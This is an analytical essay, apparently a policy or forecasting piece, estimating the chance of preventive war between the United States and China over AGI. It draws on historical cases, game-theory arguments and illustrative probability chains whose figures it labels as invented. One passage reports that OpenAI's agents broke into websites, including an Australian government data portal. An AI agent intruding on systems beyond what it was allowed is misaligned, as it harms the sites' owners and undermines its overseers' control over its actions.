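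By mid-November the U.S. and Chinese governments had not publicly explained how the channel would work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An investor quoted by The Straits Times wondered whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident. Trump and Xi planned to develop the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19, where Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release.

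A channel between technical experts might be more likely to stay open in a crisis than one between defense ministers, who have more reason to show displeasure by not answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China refused the American defense secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

A larger agreement looks unlikely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington should reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. That would deny China what it wanted most in Geneva, so the talks may make misunderstandings less likely but do little about the fear of losing the race. According to the newsletter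 AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of the Fudan center warns that unless the two countries adopt shared limits, both may become less secure as each seeks security through a technological advantage.

### When force followed anyway

Iran is a good test of the substitution argument, because the United States and Israel tried many alternatives there before bombing it. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. According to the journalist David Sanger, one American aim was to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb the plant. Iran replaced the machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

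Under the 2015 nuclear deal, which followed years of sanctions, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, and the time it would need to make enough for a bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The bombing in June 2025 seems to have added only about half a year, although that estimate was for building a whole bomb, not just making the uranium. But the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. In April 2021 an explosion, which Iran blamed on Israel, cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant. Within days Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, so sabotage meant to slow the program may have helped speed it up.

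Sabotage, sanctions and diplomacy put off an open attack on Iran for about 15 years after Stuxnet. The attack eventually came, but 15 years would be a long time in a race to AGI. The table compares Iran with other cases.

| Case | Measure short of war | Did force follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Copied the American bomb | No |
| United States, 1950 | Began work on the hydrogen bomb | No |
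| United States and allies against the Soviet bloc, 1949–94 | Export controls on advanced technology | No |
| United States against Japan, 1940–41 | Embargoes | Yes, Japan attacked |
| United Nations against Iraq, 1990–2003 | Sanctions and inspections | Yes, the United States invaded |
| United States and others against Libya, 1992–2003 | Sanctions and secret talks | Not over its weapons |
| United States and Israel against Iran, 2006–25 | Sanctions, sabotage and talks | Yes, Israel and the United States attacked |

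None of the measures the United States and the Soviet Union took against each other led to war between them. That is encouraging for an AGI race between two great powers, but nuclear weapons explain much of the peace, and it might have lasted without export controls. The embargo on Japan came before nuclear weapons existed, and Iraq and Iran could not threaten their attackers with them.

Libya gave up its nuclear program in December 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011, during an uprising, several of the same Western governments bombed the forces of Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, and rebels killed him. North Korea has cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons. A Chinese government deciding whether to accept limits on AI could distrust American promises for the same reason.

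Governments may also mistake a limited measure for an act of war. In June 1994, when the United States sought United Nations sanctions on North Korea, the North said it would regard them as a declaration of war. With cyberattacks, it can be hard to tell who is responsible. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them.

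AI agents could cause a similar mistake without anyone intending it. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, said it was unclear how the American or Chinese government would assure the other that it had not deliberately attacked if agents got into sensitive infrastructure. An incident channel would help only if the other government believed the explanation.

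An alternative to attack can also fail to prevent war because leaders do not believe it has worked. Sanctions and inspections had ended Iraq's nuclear program years before the United States invaded in 2003, but American leaders thought it was still running. A government that relies on export controls to slow a rival's AI may also struggle to tell whether they are working, since it can see the models its rival releases but not the breakthroughs the controls prevented.

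## How war could still come about

Some people who take the risk of war over AGI seriously argue that rational, well-informed leaders could weigh the costs and still decide to attack. Their argument is mainly about superintelligence, and it starts from the reasons Americans give for wanting to build it first.

### The trap in the case for racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, respond to people who want an American crash program to build superintelligence before China does. They do not claim that these people are right about the technology. They take the assumptions behind the program and work out how a rival government would act if it held the same ones:

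1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, its power would have to leap ahead suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. It would also have to be able to defeat nuclear deterrence.
2. Governments care most about survival, and they understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence, since it would lose the ability to retaliate.
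4. It would have to act before the project succeeded.
5. It might think that a limited attack, by hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, could remove the American lead without provoking an all-out nuclear war. It could reasonably prefer that risk to being permanently at America's mercy.

Anyone who wants to race to superintelligence for national security has to accept something like the first two assumptions. Some have also said publicly how they would use a lead. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who read that would have reason to worry.

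Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without risking war, and reject them all. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to beat. The United States might hide its project, but China could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers. Or China might expect to win the race, but only if it were so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

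Better security would not solve the problem either. Racing gains the United States little if China can steal American research, but China may attack if it can't steal the research. Strict security would also tend to concentrate the work in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

Most of this reasoning holds if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that AGI would. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he argues that its military advantages would be uncertain and easy to overstate, and that moving first would bring less than people expect. Katzke and Futerman partly agree, accepting that a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case other states could probably keep up. Their argument is therefore about the most extreme forecasts, and gives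 much less reason to expect a war over the kind of AGI that most sceptics discuss.

Leaders may believe the extreme forecasts, though. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters in July, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". The remark may be only a slogan, since Trump did not say what the winner would win and has let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, but a Chinese intelligence officer would still have to report it.

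The assumption that a limited attack could work is harder to defend. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit enough targets without nuclear weapons, and this objection applies here as well as to MAIM. Katzke and Futerman point to a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This suggests that people who believe AGI would give a decisive advantage will consider using force. But players are probably more willing to attack than real leaders would be, because nobody dies in a game.

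Katzke and Futerman wrote the paper to argue for cooperation. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is more than one in nine. This is much more hopeful than a race in which each side gains by speeding up, no matter what the other does. But each government would need a way to check on the other. Katzke and Futerman think it would be easy to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, although companies use the same data centers for both.

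### When promises are worth little

OscarD starts from the commitment problem, which is that a rising state cannot guarantee how it will act once it is stronger. Countries that break treaties today can expect other countries to punish them, for example by cutting trade, but a country with a decisive advantage would not need to fear punishment. OscarD estimates a better than 50% chance that a sole holder of superintelligence would have such an advantage, partly because it might outgrow the rest of the world or invent weapons nobody else could match.

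The reader who put the chance below 10% also pointed to possible defenses against drone swarms and thought it would be very hard for AI to surpass the best human hackers. Another reader expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that are almost invisible at first and grow slowly. Governments would then react to it as they did to the spread of computers in their rivals' armed forces.

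Both percentages are personal judgments, and neither is the probability of a war. Even if OscarD's estimate is right, war would require a rival to see the advantage coming, expect the worst from it, and have an attack that could prevent it. However, he also notes that satellites can show how many tanks a country has but not which algorithms run in its data centers, which is a reason to expect rivals to misjudge each other.

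A government in the lead would probably try to reassure its rivals, but Patell and Guest explain that this would be difficult. An aggressive government would also promise restraint, then break its word once it had a decisive advantage. A sincere government might change its mind or be replaced. Private ownership of the technology would not reassure rivals much either. Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as evidence of American state power.

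Still, Patell and Guest note that rivals may expect to catch up eventually, so they would need to trust the leader's promise only until then. OscarD suggests building AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. This safeguard would be very valuable if a rival could verify it, but a leader that controlled the AI might be able to retrain it.

### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Their four variables help explain why. A country that already has AGI doesn't have to guess its value, as a country about to lose the race would. The leader could use AGI to find targets, hack air defenses and plan the attack, which would make force more effective and less harmful to the leader. It would also know roughly how long it had before others caught up,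 because followers have usually matched new American models within about a year.

The leader would be safe for the moment, however, so it would have less to fear than the follower. The table uses invented numbers to show how the leader might attack anyway. As in the earlier examples, the last column adds up the risks and costs of attacking.

| Government | Ruin if it waits | Ruin after attacking | Added nuclear risk | Other costs | Total if it attacks |
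|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower facing a nuclear-armed leader | 40% | 30% | 10% | 4% | 44% |
| Leader facing a nuclear-armed follower | 12% | 6% | 10% | 4% | 20% |
| Leader facing a weak follower | 12% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 6% |

The follower is the most frightened of the three, but attacking would leave it worse off. Only the leader with a weak opponent would be better off attacking. This matches the nuclear record, in which states struck Iraq, Syria and Iran but not China. A war to preserve an AGI monopoly would therefore most likely be against a country like Iran, perhaps after it had stolen a leading model. It would probably begin with a demand that the country shut down its project and admit inspectors. That would be a preventive war over AGI, but much smaller than a war between the United States and China.

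The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949 and did not fight to keep it. In April 1950, NSC 68, a major review of American strategy, considered attacking the Soviet Union before its arsenal grew. It rejected the idea partly because it expected that bombing would not force a surrender and that Soviet forces could still take over most of Europe and Asia. A country whose lead in AGI had made its conventional forces much stronger might not be held back by these worries. But it would still face retaliation if its opponent had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack.

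Two of the usual restraints are therefore weak, because the leader would have few doubts about the value of AGI and might expect an attack to succeed. But it would also have the best alternatives. It could tighten export controls, protect its models and use its AGI to stay ahead, all of which would be safer than war. It might also have several followers, some of them allies, and bombing one would not stop the others.

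### AI sites as targets in a war over something else

The United States and China could also go to war over Taiwan, with AI playing little or no part in the decision. Both sides would then have reason to attack data centers. In an op-ed described by Fortune (2026), the retired American general David Deptula argued that data infrastructure will connect the Pentagon's long-range munitions, aircraft, missile defenses and drones. An enemy who agreed with him would want to destroy that infrastructure early in a war.

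Similarly, on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes devastating fires and power outages. A drone also damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, possibly by hitting something nearby. Murphy's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* says no country had deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime before. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes moderate damage but extensive disruption, from banking to consumer services.

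Iran's data centers were targets too. On March 11 a strike hit one in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, depended on a data center to pay its members, and that this center was hit early in the war. The Guard also reportedly threatened to strike Stargate, a large AI data center in the Emirates, if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) points out that companies built such sites to keep out intruders, and that the sites have little protection against drones and missiles.

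Iran launched these attacks in retaliation, in a war that its enemies had started, so they were not preventive. The Amazon sites provided cloud computing to customers in the Middle East, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to slow American progress toward AGI. The attacks do show that a government at war will treat commercial data centers as targets, and that fairly cheap drones can disable them. But they are little guide to how the United States would react to a strike on its own territory in peacetime, because the sites were abroad and the war had already begun.

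An attacker might also damage AI research without meaning to. The Modern War Institute reports that companies are overhauling many ordinary data centers to run AI as well. A single training run may soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city, so bombing the electricity grid could stop AI work.

A deliberate attack on a rival's AI projects becomes more attractive during a war because the two countries are already suffering much of the harm it would cause. Suppose that destroying a rival's main AI sites would lower a government's risk of ruin by 4 points. In peacetime, the attack would add 5 points of nuclear risk and 4 points of other harm, so the government should not attack. In a war over Taiwan, trade would already have stopped and many people would have died. If bombing the sites then added only 1 point of nuclear risk and 1 point of other harm, it would be worth doing. President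 Johnson's advisers reasoned along these lines in 1964, when they agreed to reconsider attacking China's nuclear program if the United States and China were already at war.

The numbers depend on where the sites are. Bombing data centers in Virginia or Inner Mongolia might raise the risk of nuclear war by far more than 1 percentage point, even during a war. American companies' data centers in other countries would be safer targets for China, but destroying them would do less to slow American research.

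Expectations about AGI could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. If Chinese leaders thought that within three years American AI would make the island impossible to take, they would have less reason to compromise now. Fear of Russia's growth affected German leaders in much the same way in 1914. A war over Taiwan could then be partly a preventive war over AI, even if neither government said so.

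A crisis of this kind would remove several of the restraints. It would provide a trigger for war, which AGI alone may not, and once fighting started, economic losses and measures such as export controls would do little to restrain either side. Nuclear weapons would still give both governments a strong reason to avoid war and, if it started anyway, to leave some targets alone.

### Strikes that leaders expect to stay limited

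Leaders could also attack AI projects in peacetime because they expect a small strike to have small consequences. Katzke and Futerman think non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, since a non-nuclear strike would seem less likely to bring massive retaliation.

A government could attack because it underestimates the risk of escalation. Suppose a strike on a rival's data centers would lower its risk of ruin by 5 percentage points, and the lost trade would be as bad for it as a 1-point rise in that risk. The government thinks there is a 10% chance that the strike will lead to open war, and a 10% chance that such a war would go nuclear. The nuclear risk is then 1%, and the strike looks worthwhile. But if the real chance of open war is 50%, which the government would find out only after the strike, the nuclear risk is 5%. Together with the lost trade, that outweighs the benefit of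 attacking.

The other side would also have trouble recognizing a strike as limited. American aircraft would probably have to destroy Chinese air defenses before they could bomb data centers deep inside China, and this could look like the start of a much larger attack. The aircraft might also hit launchers for the DF-26, a Chinese missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If China fired long-range missiles at data centers in the United States, Americans would not know until the missiles landed whether they carried nuclear warheads.

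Recent experience may encourage leaders to underestimate these risks. The American strikes on Iran in June 2025 led to a ceasefire within two days, but a much larger war followed eight months later. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so neither round of fighting shows how China would respond.

The CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, published in August 2026, is one of the most detailed public discussions of using force against a Chinese AGI project. Its summary recommends a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" against such a project, and does not mention bombing. The passages TechRadar quotes list bombing last, after infiltration and cyberattack, as the option that would "carry the most escalation risk". At an online event about the report, Stokes said that agencies such as the Defense Department should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify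 such actions.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it the height of recklessness to bomb Chinese data centers because of how China might use them, and warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Global Times argued that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers or power grids could count as a strategic threat. TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether the same reasoning would entitle China to bomb American data centers. That last question is close to Katzke and Futerman's argument, since a case for attacking a rival's AGI project is also a case for the rival to attack yours.

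Stokes's report is evidence that a well-connected Washington think tank considers a strike worth studying, though not that the American government plans one. Stokes would try sabotage before bombs, which supports the sceptics. But the exercise his report recommends could cover attacks to keep an American monopoly as well as attacks to prevent a Chinese one, and Chinese military planners will probably assume it does.

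Nuclear deterrence might not prevent a limited strike, because it works only if the attacker expects escalation. But bombing a few data centers would probably delay a large, dispersed rival by only months, and bombing hundreds would no longer be a limited strike.

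## Combining the arguments into an estimate

Any of the restraints that keep a government from attacking a rival over AGI can fail. Its leaders might overrate the technology, expect a strike not to escalate, or lose faith in export controls. The risk of war depends on how likely these failures are to happen together, which is hard to judge by intuition. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) note that people tend to combine evidence by adding, although the rules of probability often require multiplying. If an attack requires five conditions that each seem fairly possible, it can therefore seem fairly possible too, even when it is very unlikely. Listing the steps and multiplying their probabilities avoids that mistake, but it can lead us to treat the steps as unrelated.

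### Five steps to a deliberate attack

Before a government openly attacked a nuclear-armed rival over AGI, its leaders would have to reach five conclusions. The chances in the table are invented for illustration.

| Step | What leaders must conclude | Overall chance | Chance if they fear lasting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | A rival's AGI would bring it lasting dominance | 15% | 15% |
| Window | They can attack now, and waiting would make it harder | 40% | 70% |
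| Effectiveness | Force would stop the rival | 20% | 40% |
| Risk | The nuclear and economic dangers are acceptable | 10% | 30% |
| Alternatives | No cheaper measure would do as well | 50% | 70% |
| All five | | 0.06% | 0.9% |

The last three steps apply the decision test from the first section, w0 − w1 > q + c with no better measure available, as the leaders judge it. The result is the chance of an open attack, which is somewhat higher than the chance of war because the rival may choose not to fight back.

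Past crises stopped short of war at different steps. In 1964 American officials did not think a Chinese bomb mattered enough to justify war. In 1994 the Clinton administration did take North Korea's program that seriously, but it feared the war and found an alternative.

The 15% for belief is low partly because followers in AI have stayed within about a year of the leader. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at about the same time. They add that even a state with a temporary lead would be unsure how large the lead was and how long it would last, which makes dramatic action less attractive.

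Multiplying the overall chances gives 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0006, or about one in 1,700. Judged by this figure alone, the danger would seem negligible.

### Why the steps depend on each other

That calculation is valid only if the steps are independent, meaning that one step doesn't change the likelihood of the others. But a leader who fears permanent domination is also likely to think that each new data center leaves less time to act, that a risky strike is more attractive because the alternative seems to be subjugation, and that export controls are too slow. Mueller sees no clear reason why deterrence should be less effective in disputes over AI, "unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous", which is the belief in the table.

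Japan's leaders in 1941 reached a similar set of conclusions together. Their fear of national decline also made them more willing to believe that a war could end in a compromise, even though they would probably lose a long one.

Each probability in the product should assume that the earlier steps have happened. The last column of the table does this simply, by assuming that fear of dominance makes the four later steps more likely and that they are otherwise independent. The product is then 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.9%, roughly fifteen times higher than if all the steps were treated as independent.

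The two columns are consistent. If leaders would see a window 70% of the time when they feared dominance and 35% of the time when they did not, the overall chance of seeing one would be 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.35, or 40%. A forecaster who multiplied the five overall chances could therefore be wrong by a factor of fifteen even if each chance was right. Those five figures alone show only that the answer is between 0% and 10%, the smallest of the five.

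Forecasters can also make the same mistake at every step. If a forecaster gave the belief a 15% chance and a government then adopted it, the forecaster would learn that AI was more impressive than expected or that leaders were easier to frighten. Either would be a reason to raise the later estimates too. People find it hard to make this adjustment in advance, because they have to imagine being wrong about the first step while still holding the view of the world that made it seem unlikely.

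Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding either "wonder weapons" that come with AGI or the option of striking first makes the competition less stable. These results depend on the payoffs Root chose, so they are weak evidence of what governments would do. But they illustrate how the same belief can raise both the fear of losing and the appeal of force.

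Some links between the steps reduce the risk. Leaders who think AGI is extremely powerful may also expect a rival that is close to it to defend itself better. Mazarr argues that a state able to reach superintelligence before it was hit could stop the other side from attacking at all. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, so fear of AI itself may counteract fear of the rival.

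### Which step matters most

Because the chances of the steps are multiplied together, raising the chance of the belief from 15% to 60% multiplies either result by four, from 0.06% to 0.24% or from 0.9% to 3.5%. The next table shows how the result would change if one step became certain and the others stayed the same, using the chain in which fear makes the later steps more likely.

| Step made certain | Chance used before | Chance of attack |
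|---|---|---|
| Belief | 15% | 5.9% |
| Risk | 30% | 2.9% |
| Effectiveness | 40% | 2.2% |
| Window | 70% | 1.3% |
| Alternatives | 70% | 1.3% |

The probability that leaders are convinced of AI's power has the most room to rise, and raising it also raises the probabilities of the other steps. This partly supports Clark's view that the risk of conflict depends mainly on whether leaders are convinced. But even if they were fully convinced, the estimated chance of an attack would be only about 1 in 17, because they would still have to expect force to work and accept the danger of nuclear war.

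Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a comparable chain of probabilities, though it concerns sabotage and uses only his personal estimates. He estimates a 70% chance that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he estimates a 60% chance that it takes action that delays American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. Delaney describes the steps as largely independent, but the multiplication doesn't require that, because each estimate already takes the earlier steps into account.

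The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China delays American AI and the United States does not back down. This could stop short of war, since China might use only hackers and the Americans might carry on in better-protected data centers. It would still be a dangerous confrontation, and it is far more likely than the open attack in the five-step chain. Much of the difference comes from the first step, where using 70% for the belief instead of 15% would raise the chance of an open attack from 0.9% to 4.1%. Delaney was judging how China would see superintelligence, a more extreme technology than the AGI that most sceptics have in mind.

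A reader who can't choose between the estimates should average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. The higher estimates will mostly determine the result. For example, a reader who thinks there is a three-in-four chance that 0.06% is right and a one-in-four chance that 3.5% is right should estimate about 0.9%, which is fifteen times the figure they think is probably right.

### Other routes to war

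The five steps cover one route to preventive war, a deliberate attack on a nuclear power. Burdette and Demelash think an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is likelier, and the same steps also suggest this. If the target had no nuclear weapons, leaders might accept the risk 80% of the time instead of 30%. A state that already had AGI would also have better alternatives to war, so it might reject them only 50% of the time. The estimate is then 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.7%, about twice the chance of an attack on a nuclear rival. Most of this risk would be of a war between a great power and a much weaker state.

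War could also grow out of a crisis that nobody planned. Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear first strike is less likely than one driven by mutual fear in an intense crisis or the early days of a war. The five-step chain leaves out this path to war, so it understates the total risk.

But listing more routes to war can make the total too high. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how small overestimates add up when someone sums many possible causes of the same event. Suppose there are ten routes to war, each with a true chance of 1%, and a forecaster gives each one 4%. The forecaster's total is 40%, while the true total is at most 10%. If the routes are independent, allowing for overlap between them lowers the forecaster's total only to 34% (1 − 0.96^10), so most of the error comes from the inflated 4%. A war over Taiwan in which both sides bomb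 data centers belongs on the list only if AGI helped to cause it.

### Why history gives a higher number

The record of rising powers, roughly adjusted for the period since 1945, suggested about an 8% chance that the declining side would start a preventive war. That is about nine times the 0.9% from the chain and more than a hundred times the 0.06%.

Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about whether leaders see a power shift happening. Historians listed rivalries in which one side was overtaking the other, and the leaders usually knew it. The chain gives only a 15% chance that leaders would see a rival's AGI as a shift of that kind. If we assume that they do, the remaining four steps come to 5.9%, which is close to the historical rate of 8%. Multiplying that 8% by 15% gives 1.2%, which is close to the chain's 0.9%.

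The two figures are close partly by luck, because the chances in the chain are invented. The comparison is more useful as a check on the overall chances in the first table. Multiplying those as if the steps were independent gives only 0.4% for the last four steps, a twentieth of the historical 8%. Nuclear weapons could explain some of that gap, but the 8% already makes some allowance for them, so 0.4% is probably too low.

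The historical figure is also rough, and it covers wars over anything from territory to alliances. But it includes wars that began in ways nobody would have thought to list. Published forecasts of great-power war are hard to compare with either figure because they usually cover war for any reason.

A reasonable estimate for the probability of a deliberate attack on a nuclear-armed rival is about 1% if leaders are unlikely to expect lasting dominance from AGI. If that expectation is likely, at the 60% probability used above, the estimate is 3.5% from the chain and 4.8% from the historical record.

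### Signs that should change the estimate

Each sign in the table bears mainly on one or two of the steps. The last column shows whether it should raise or lower the chance of a deliberate attack.

| Sign | Step | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the country that is behind say that losing the race means permanent subjugation | Belief | Up |
| Leaders talk more about losing control of AI than about losing to a rival | Belief, alternatives | Down |
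| The leader's advantage grows well beyond a year | Belief, window | Up |
| A government sets a public limit on a rival's AI project | Window | Up |
| A country's AI work depends on a few enormous sites | Effectiveness | Up |
| A country finishes dispersing and hardening its AI sites | Effectiveness | Down |
| A country puts more of its nuclear forces where they would survive an attack | Risk | Down |
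| Trade between the rivals collapses | Risk, alternatives | Up |
| Talks end, or nobody answers the channel for AI incidents | Alternatives | Up |
| The rivals agree on limits that each can check | Belief, alternatives | Down |

Public statements are the easiest of these signs to find and among the least reliable. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. LawAI, which studies law and AI, writes that many leaders expect AGI to be militarily decisive, but the person it quotes is Dario Amodei, who runs an AI company and is not a military leader. Mueller expects foreign governments to trust a country's actions over its words when the two conflict, and forecasters can do the same.

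Dispersing AI projects to protect them can make an attack more tempting until the dispersal is complete. Mueller notes that most such measures add little offensive power, so they should not frighten a rival much. The estimated probability of preventive war should still rise during construction and fall afterwards.

Changes in nuclear forces are also ambiguous. LawAI expects countries to take serious risks to keep their nuclear threat credible if AGI endangers it. Putting a country's missiles on high alert would make rivals less likely to risk a deliberate attack on it. But it would also show that the country's leaders fear for their deterrent, and it would make accidental war more likely. Sending more submarines to sea would raise the risk of accidental war much less.

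When a sign appears, a forecaster should change the probability of each step it affects and multiply the probabilities again. If trade between the United States and China collapsed, the forecaster might raise the chance that leaders accept the risk from 30% to 40%, because they would have less to lose. The chance that they reject the alternatives might rise from 70% to 80%, because they could no longer threaten to cut off trade. The estimate would go from 0.9% to 1.3%. If a crisis over Taiwan caused the collapse, the talks would probably end and the missiles go on alert in the same week. The forecaster should estimate the effect of the crisis once, instead of raising the estimate again for each sign.
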